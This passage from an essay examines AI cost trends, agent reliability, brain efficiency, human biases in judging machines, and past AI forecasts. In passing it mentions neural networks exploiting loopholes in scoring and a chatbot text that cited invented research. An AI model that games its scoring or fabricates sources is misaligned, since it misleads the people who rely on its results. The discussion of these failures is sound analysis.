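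### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on hard science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar, but it rested on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

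Over the same period, the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can happen at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the cost still rises tenfold. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, which helps explain why the best results cost so much. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast when they held spending constant.

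Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted price per token for a model of given quality fell much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Even a fivefold fall would be 80 per cent. Part of the difference is that Zhu followed prices across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly for the cheapest way to reach each score. But even the prices of the cheapest good models in Zhu's data fell by only about 37 to 57 per cent a year. Zhu's main index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

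Buyers care about the price of a completed task, which can be high even when tokens are cheap if the model uses many of them. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, and withdrew an earlier result on this. The main difficulty was that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Luke Emberson and David Roodman had estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about thirteenfold a year from 2023, and Epoch AI gave the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models used in Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they neither confirm nor refute it.

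There is good evidence that the price for a machine to reach a given test score has fallen a lot, though how much depends on the test and the period. The evidence about whole jobs, which are what people are paid to do, is weaker.

### The price of reliability

Machines already seem much cheaper than human labour on some tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks at their "50 per cent time horizon". METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

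Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so METR also reports a horizon for 80 per cent success. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of almost five hours but an 80 per cent horizon of under half an hour. By May 2026 METR had put a newer model's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, though it considered its tasks too few or too short to measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

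The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to think about the drop. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. If the agent's 50 per cent horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P = (1/2)^(t/h)

If an agent's 50 per cent horizon is ten hours, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, 90 per cent on tasks of 1.5 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than nine minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon shrank even faster than this formula predicts as the required success rate rose.

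Failures can cost far more than the machine's time. Suppose a job costs $1,000 when a person does it and $30 when an agent tries, and the agent succeeds half the time. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost is $530. If checking each attempt costs another $200, the average rises to $730, and most of the apparent saving is gone. But if checking is free and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, at an average cost of $60. Cheap machine labour is therefore most valuable where mistakes are easy to detect.

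Mathematics is such a case, because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and importance. Epoch gave each model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and four other leading models solved none.

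The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions, although the successful attempts were cheap on their own. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The total across all attempts was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, which is about six months' pay for a mathematician earning $90,000 a year. That may be a good price, since people had also failed to solve these problems. Writing the proofs in Lean adds to the cost. OpenAI's proof for an earlier Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

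These results were soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Although this is strong evidence of what machines can do, it gives little indication of the cost. Epoch had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, including how much computing they use.

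Failed attempts also account for most of the spending on other long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of sustained work at a computer, between 83 and 99 per cent of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved. Astra cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each it didn't. Including failures, it cost $838 per solved task, compared with $19 for Hunyuan hy4, a much cheaper and weaker model. An agent that could predict its failures early and stop would save most of the money.

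### Is the brain close to the best possible design?

By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain does about 110 times as much computation per unit of energy as the data centre that trained Grok 4. Some writers on AI argue that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between energy, volume and speed, so no machine built on ordinary principles could do much better on all three.

They point out that in both brains and chips, most of the energy goes on moving signals. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one signal a second and the brain uses 20 watts, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. By their estimate, a wire in a modern chip uses between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹² joules to carry one binary digit a millimetre, and reliable wires could be perhaps ten times better. So if a typical signal in the brain travels about a millimetre, nerve fibres are already about as energy-efficient as good wires.

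A critic can point to a much lower limit, Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses tens of millions of times that much for each signal. Defenders of the argument reply that Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit in place, and that sending one reliably down a noisy wire takes far more energy. This reply is reasonable for ordinary wires, but light and superconductors can carry signals with smaller losses. However, optical parts are bulky and superconducting circuits need extreme cold.

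A more serious weakness is that the argument is about the energy each signal takes, not how many signals a thought requires. A person who works out 48 × 25 by adding up twenty-five 48s is wasting effort, however little energy each addition takes. Nobody has shown that the brain solves problems with close to the fewest possible signals. Even if the brain has the best possible trade-off between speed, energy and space, a machine can be faster by using more energy and space. Needing more of both would be a disadvantage for a robot that has to carry its own battery, but much less of one for a data centre.

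Chips are becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued, it would close a 110-fold gap in about 14 years. Analogue hardware of the kind Hinton proposed for mortal computation might close it sooner, though models trained on it would be hard to copy. Better software also helps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported nearly twice as much agent work. But the power needed to train the leading models has doubled every year, because companies have used the efficiency gains to build larger models.

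The energy needed for each operation is falling, and so is the price of reaching a given test score. Nobody has established that the price of doing a whole job reliably is falling at a similar rate, and companies disclose too little about their training data to show whether models are learning from less of it. Of these requirements, only the energy needed to move and erase information has a known physical minimum. No law of physics requires a learner to read 11 trillion words or use 310 gigawatt-hours, since children learn to talk with far fewer words and far less energy.

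## Whether tests and judges are biased against machines

A falling price for a test score matters only if the score measures a useful ability. Some philosophers argue that tests often make machines look less able than they are because the people who design the tests overestimate humans. Psychologists have found that people also think less of a picture or a story if they believe a machine made it. But people can also overestimate machines, and computer scientists have worried about this since the first chatbot appeared in the 1960s.

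### Buckner on anthropofabulation

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a bias he had noticed in research on animals. People with this bias define a mental ability by how humans use it and exaggerate how well humans do so. For example, experimenters have compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas. Anyone who assumes that human reasoning doesn't depend on such comforts will attribute the children's better scores to greater intelligence.

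Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics treat neural networks in a similar way. He discusses four complaints: that the networks need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can tell why they decide as they do, and that they exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. His general reply is that people have more of these failings than they like to think. He leaves language models aside and doesn't claim to have shown that networks think as we do.

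He is also suspicious of the words "real" and "genuine". Some critics have reserved "real" learning for learners who can give a formal demonstration of what they have learned, a standard that excludes neural networks but also children learning to walk.

### How many examples does a child see?

DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo on more than 160,000 recorded games and then on over 100 million games against itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than about 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo had roughly 2,000 times as much practice. Critics conclude that people learn in a fundamentally different way.

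Buckner answers that people get more practice than common sense suggests. Human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 or 7,000 views of it, many from different angles, even though the toy seems like a single example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreams, and sometimes invents new ones. Recordings from the brain cells of sleeping rats show the rats exploring maze routes they never took while awake. Buckner thinks that, with replays included, ten minutes with a toy might count as tens of thousands of examples. Similarly, he argues that adults who learn a new written character after seeing it once have already spent years reading and writing other characters.

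This correction is fair, but it has to apply to machines too. Engineers usually show a network each photograph many times during training, and they don't count every showing as a new photograph. Successive views of one toy also have much more in common than photographs of different toys. For Go, the correction could still be large, because a professional imagines many continuations for each move she plays. A large correction is much less plausible for language. If a model trains on 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, replay would close the gap only if the child's brain went over every word 100,000 times.

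### The panda and the gibbon

In one demonstration, a neural network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers altered the photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Critics see such "adversarial examples" as proof that the network never knew what a panda was.

Other adversarial examples look like meaningless patterns to people, yet a network labels them with high confidence. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people some of these patterns and had them choose from a list of labels. The participants guessed the network's choices with high accuracy. Buckner infers that the network may have been right about what the patterns look like. A person who sees a duck in an inkblot also knows that it isn't a duck, but nobody had trained the network to distinguish what something looks like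 from what it is, or given it the option of answering "none of these".

That reply doesn't help with the panda, which still looks like a panda to everyone. For this case Buckner cites an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial examples and found that they did well on ordinary photographs. When the researchers instead removed the features that make networks easy to fool, the networks did worse on ordinary photographs. These invisible patterns are therefore useful clues to what a photograph shows. Buckner thinks we should no more fault a network for noticing them than fault Einstein for seeing things in equations that others missed.

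Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, cite the same experiment as evidence that networks rely on superficial features, so their object recognition is brittle. Which reading is better depends on the task. A faint pattern that usually accompanies gibbons is a legitimate clue for a network that has to guess the labels of ordinary photographs. But if the network has to identify the animal in front of the camera, it has made a mistake, because the animal is still a panda. Buckner's argument shows that the network has learned something real about photographs, but not that it would be safe to put in a car. He accepts that someone could use a sticker to make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

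### Failing for the wrong reason

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, begin by distinguishing competence from performance. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a nervous student may know the subject and still fail. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test language models question the models' successes but accept their failures as evidence of incompetence.

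One form of this bias, called "auxiliary oversight", is blaming a failure on missing competence when something incidental caused it. An example is a test of grammar with sentences like "The keys that the man by the doors is holding are rusty", in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2024 and gave the models a few worked examples first. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

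Arithmetic is another case, because some of language models' mistakes come from how they read numbers. A model reads text in chunks, so it may split 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. Someone adding on paper would group the digits from the right, as 1, 234 and 567, so that thousands line up with thousands. Voudouris and colleagues report that making models group digits this way can greatly improve their sums.

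A machine's defenders can blame any failure on some hidden obstacle. That explanation is credible only if the machine succeeds once the obstacle is removed, as the models did when Lampinen gave them worked examples. Even then, the examples might have taught the models something about the grammar as well as explaining the task. His comparison is fair because the people had practice too, but it doesn't establish how much either group knew beforehand.

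Millière and Rathkopf's other main charge is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a machine's method because it is unlike ours. Suppose a model learns a general way of adding numbers that no person uses. If it works on numbers the model has never seen, they argue, the model can add. They don't defend every strange method. A model that had memorised all the sums of numbers up to 1,000 would also be adding in an inhuman way, but it would fail on larger numbers. Their view is therefore compatible with Maudlin's reply to the charge of bias, that it is ordinary caution to ask how a machine gets its answers, because its method is evidence of how it will handle new questions.

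### Which human sets the standard?

Comparing a machine with "a human" can mean comparing it with an average person, an expert or an ideal that nobody meets. In Kabbach's example, most people accept perfect spelling as the standard but never quite reach it, so a machine that spells perfectly meets the ideal without behaving like an average person. Kabbach calls the pursuit of correct or exceptional behaviour "artificial smartness", and thinks companies prefer it because few customers want a machine that makes mistakes. In anthropofabulation, a critic often switches standards without noticing, describing human ability by its ideal and then marking a machine down for errors that most people make.

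Even a precise comparison with humans can mislead, because a percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in 2024 and found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that the same score was below the 69th percentile among all candidates in a more typical sitting, around the 62nd among first-time takers, and around the 48th among those who passed.

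The right standard depends on the question. A law firm that wants to replace a lawyer should compare the machine with people who passed the bar exam. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can reason about the law at all could compare it with an average adult, who would fail that exam. Comparing a machine with an ideal reasoner is useful for finding errors, but it is a poor test of human-level ability because no human would pass.

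### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, where the player must work out the rules and the goal by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. AI models take the test through software called a harness, which tells the model what is happening and sends back its moves. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

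The foundation's Standard harness, which produced the lower score, gives models from every company the same support. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the material a model can take into account at one time. A model that explores for a long time collects more material than it can easily handle, so something has to determine what it keeps.

Millière and Rathkopf could cite the lower score as a reason to watch for auxiliary oversight. They note that models often solve harder problems when they can write out intermediate steps, just as people do better with pen and paper. Perhaps Astra could always work out the games and only needed better notes. But deciding what to remember is arguably part of exploring an unfamiliar place. A person who makes those decisions unaided shows an ability that Astra may get partly from OpenAI's software.

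Testing Astra without a harness cannot settle this, because without one it could not make a single move. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since they all get the same help, and the foundation uses it for that. The other score is more relevant to what machines can do, because people use a model together with its software. It would still help to know whether the software works as well on games that OpenAI's engineers did not have in mind when they designed it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

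"People can solve every environment" does not necessarily mean that each person can. If ten people each solved six environments out of ten, but not the same six, they might together solve all ten. The group would then score 100 per cent and the average person 60. Astra's 62.7 per cent would be below human level if the standard was the group's score, but above it if the standard was the average person's.

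### What people call human after reading about AI

Human judges can be biased even when the test is fair. Aaronson and Davis disagreed about whether people belittle a skill once a machine has it, and they had only their memories as evidence. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a related idea in 2023. They divided human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think it lacks, such as humour, beliefs and a personality.

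In the main test, as described by Stanford's business school, Santoro and Monin split around 800 people into two groups. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI seems to lack than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, and found it across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

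But their participants did not rate logic, memory or language, which machines seemed to have, as any less essential. They only raised their ratings of the attributes machines seemed to lack, which is only part of what Aaronson described. They were also rating what is essential to being human, not what takes intelligence. Someone can think love is more central to human life than chess and still think chess takes intelligence.

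Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether regular users of such tools would respond the same way. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar effect in art. After ChatGPT's release, people on Reddit's art forums and critics writing for Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In a preregistered experiment, people who first judged an AI-made sculpture gave such criteria more weight when they then judged a human-made one.

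Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, however, report in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* (2024) that people introduced to ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind was unique in what it could do, and even in what it could feel. People may defend human uniqueness when they read about AI in general and doubt it when they watch a program at work, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

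### The same picture with a different label

The clearest evidence of biased judges comes from experiments that change only the label on a work. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet and colleagues found that people liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe if they thought AI had made it. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* reports that the study included four experiments, one of them large and preregistered, and that people were also less likely to want to buy a poster with the AI label.

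Another experiment used only pictures made by AI but told people that humans had made some of them. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* (2023), people rated the supposedly human pictures higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The label had the largest effect on ratings of deeper qualities, such as meaning and worth.

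Some of this preference may be reasonable. A letter from a friend means more than an identical letter from a stranger, and Aaronson would say that a picture means more if it came from someone who could not be rerun. People can have either preference without being mistaken about the object. Calling one picture more beautiful is harder to defend, because the two look exactly alike. The experiments show that people care who made a work and that this affects how they see it, but not that people would misjudge a machine's proof or diagnosis.

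Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) have since found that people persistently judge creative writing more harshly if they believe that AI produced it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that this bias was very hard to change. This extends the earlier finding from pictures to texts, but it still concerns creative work, where people often care about the author.

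### Judging an AI's arguments

For *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), Cun, Ren and colleagues asked 129 students in China to rate the logic of two short texts from 1 to 5. Both texts were about how family education might explain why Chinese children lack critical thinking. A language model from the Chinese company Baidu wrote one, and a student wrote the other. The participants weren't told which was which, but around nine in ten guessed correctly.

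Before rating the texts, 80 of the students heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument. They gave the AI text an average of 3.46 and the human text 3.78. The 49 students who had no lecture gave them 3.56 and 4.20. The human text's lead was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first group and half of one in the second. The lecture made almost no difference to the AI text's score, but the students who attended it rated the human text lower.

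The human text might have been better, so a preference for it isn't evidence of bias. Cun and colleagues rely more on the reasons students gave for their preferences. The AI text had a clear structure but no real evidence, and some of the research it cited was invented. The human text was vivid and fluent but had little effective reasoning. Students tended to praise the strengths of the text they preferred and overlook its faults. Those who preferred the human text mistook its fluency for logic, while those who preferred the AI text believed its invented research was real. One participant wrote: "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one."

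A second study recruited 233 student volunteers and compared scores from 204 responses. Half rated the human text higher, about a third rated the AI text higher, and the rest scored them equally. The human text averaged 3.60 and the AI text 3.36. Cun and colleagues also measured attitudes to AI and concluded that people's opinion of its logic had influenced their ratings.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study is better evidence that people read one-sidedly than that they are biased against machines. Reading a weak AI text might have lowered a student's opinion of AI's logic, rather than the opinion affecting how the student judged the text. As labelled, one of the paper's tables suggests that students who preferred the AI text had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic than those who preferred the human one, which contradicts the paper's own text. The study also used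 only one pair of texts, so we can't separate students' attitudes to AI from their reactions to those particular paragraphs.

### From ELIZA to Clever Hans

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mostly by turning people's words into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Crediting a program with understanding because it talks like a person is now called the ELIZA effect.

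The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers are vulnerable to it too. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, she recommends six principles from the study of babies and animals:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
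3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint you.

Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904, a commission concluded that his abilities were genuine, since he could answer even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

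Psychologists are equally strict about human babies, which is the kind of scrutiny of human abilities that Buckner asks for. In 2007, a team reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second team pointed out that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill, but only when it got help. When they made it bounce when it was pushed down instead, the babies' preference changed. The first team criticised this experiment, but in 2024 a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

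Mitchell and her colleagues applied similar scrutiny to OpenAI's o3 and two other models, using simple puzzles about coloured grids. The models received the colours as numbers and had to give the rule as well as the answer. When their answer was correct, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Sometimes they relied on the numbers, which were just codes for colours. Their scores therefore overstated how well they had grasped the concepts. When the models worked from pictures, their scores understated their grasp, because the models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid and so failed to apply it.

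### Mitchell and Webb on letter puzzles

Researchers can follow all six principles and still disagree. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver must say what happens to "pqrs" if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models the same sort of puzzle, but with some letters of the alphabet swapped. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to make analogies wasn't robust.

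Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting might be an incidental obstacle. Webb and colleagues also reported that a model could solve the new puzzles when it could write and run its own code. This supports their explanation, but Mitchell could point out that people needed no such tool. As with Astra's two scores, the conclusion depends on whether we are assessing the model alone or the model with its tools. The original models still failed to apply a familiar skill in a slightly unfamiliar setting, which matters to anyone relying on them.

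### When the training data contain the test

A language model's training data may have included a test question and its answer. Mitchell lists this among the reasons to distrust high scores. The data may also have included questions so similar that the model can piece together an answer without having the general ability being tested.

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro thinks critics often use such doubts to avoid admitting that a machine is intelligent. In *The Mimicry Trap*, he compares these doubts with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had written it, but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, since Wheatley was a person whose humanity others denied. He compares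 only the reasoning. A critic who had decided in advance that Wheatley could only imitate would not be persuaded by any poem, and would treat even her education as evidence against her.

Gilestro is right about critics who would accept no evidence, but he also includes the charge that models have memorised their training data, and that charge can be tested. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular test. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored nearly the same on both, so memorisation is a poor reason to dismiss their results.

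### Trusting machines too much

People in experiments have also relied on machines that didn't deserve it. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half of them had watched it guide them badly minutes earlier but still trusted it, perhaps because they assumed that nobody would put an unsafe robot in a public building.

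Expertise doesn't always protect people from relying too much on a machine. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without it. They had some reason to rely on GPT-4, since it improved their work on other tasks, but they had difficulty telling the two kinds of task apart.

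Flattery also helps a machine to seem reliable. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received made-up predictions that supposedly came from an AI. They found positive predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Psychologists have long known that people respond to horoscopes in much the same way, so the weakness isn't specific to AI, though a chatbot can flatter millions of people individually.

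Seeing a mind in a machine can change how people see one another. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people attribute a more humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional skills, and then see actual people as less human. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, one of their experiments used a dancing robot. The effect reversed when they told people that the robot had superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, perhaps because it then seemed too different from a person to compare with one.

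### Both mistakes at once

People tend to mark machines down for creativity and meaning but trust them too much for directions or facts, so these experiments don't show a simple bias for or against machines. The same reader might think a chatbot's poem worthless because a chatbot wrote it, then believe a reference the chatbot invented. In Cun and colleagues' study, both kinds of error appeared among students reading the same two texts.

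The two biases therefore don't cancel out, and raising or lowering every machine's score wouldn't correct for them. Nobody can infer from them how intelligent machines are, because a biased judge may still reach the right verdict. But they are a reason to change how the comparison is run, such as by giving people and machines the same instructions and practice, writing new questions, and asking for the method as well as the answer. Hiding the author's name is only a partial remedy, because most of Cun and colleagues' students could recognise the AI's style.

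Tests are least open to bias when someone can check the answer without regard to who produced it, as when a computer verifies a proof. Verdicts on whether a story is creative or a chatbot understands what it is told depend much more on the judge, and the experiments give good reason to distrust such first impressions, whether for or against the machine.

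## What the record of predictions shows

Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed. We would expect people who overrated human intelligence to have usually predicted too little from machines, and people who dismissed it as "just computation" and overlooked how much computation it takes to have usually predicted too much. There are well-known examples of both errors, but a wrong forecast is evidence against a view of the mind only if the forecaster relied on that view.

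### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver program, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. He had some reason for confidence, because a program he had written with Allen Newell had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. He expected the same method, a search guided by rules of thumb, to work for chess.

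Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. Simon was right that a machine could beat the world champion by searching, but he badly underestimated how much searching it would take. A program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote at IBM in 1957 took eight minutes to examine about 2,400 positions before each move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly 40 million times as fast.

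Hubert Dreyfus mocked Simon's forecast in 1965 and pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He thought good players see which part of the board matters and consider only a few moves there, instead of counting through possibilities. Nobody knew how to program that. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program. He later insisted that he had only described the programs of the day and had never said computers couldn't play well, but his argument gave readers little reason to expect that they soon would.

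In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against Kasparov in 1996, and Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

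### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's kind of search would not work. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

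Coulom's guess was reasonable for the programs he knew, which were improving steadily but still needed a head start of several stones to beat top professionals. AlphaGo departed from that trend because DeepMind added neural networks that evaluated positions and proposed moves.

### Forecasts that were too high

Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither prediction came true. Both men generalised from programs that did well at small, well-defined problems.

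In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, because the networks could learn from many more scans than any doctor sees. Networks did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

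Some recent forecasts overestimated progress by less than earlier ones. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They extrapolated from test scores and expected AI to speed up its own development. When they later graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, something they expected in two years would take about three.

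In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level software engineer. In July 2026, he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

### Aaronson's thesis and his bet

Scott Aaronson's 2024 thesis, that machines will match the best humans in any suitably objective contest, is harder to score. He expects AI on the current approach to do this, and says it is "only a matter of years". He excludes contests designed to tell humans from machines, arguably including the games of ARC-AGI-3, and contests with too few examples of play. He makes no claim about work without objective rules, such as deciding what kind of song nobody has thought of writing yet. Penrose's challenge to "just see" that the axioms of set theory are consistent doesn't count either, because Aaronson knows of no way to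 measure whether a machine has seen it.

He calls the thesis falsifiable despite its "weasel phrases". But he gives no final year, so a contest that machines keep losing would count against the thesis only gradually. One current example is the strategy card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, well below a top player with fifty hours of practice.

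Aaronson did name a year for one contest. He bet Ernest Davis $100 that by 2026 an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. When he announced the bet, GPT-4 struggled with olympiad problems, and Davis thought it would "ignominiously flunk" any advanced course that required complex proofs.

In July 2024 a DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems for it, and it took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that DeepMind's model worked under the same conditions as the contestants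 and that the IMO's president confirmed its score. OpenAI hired its own judges to grade its model's answers.

Aaronson won the bet before the deadline on the terms he stated, though neither man seems to have said publicly whether Davis paid. DeepMind's result alone met those terms, so any doubt about OpenAI's marking doesn't change the outcome. Both models failed the sixth and hardest problem, which only six of the 630 contestants solved completely. At the 2026 olympiad, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42.

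In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 per cent, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and admitted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

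### What groups of forecasters expected

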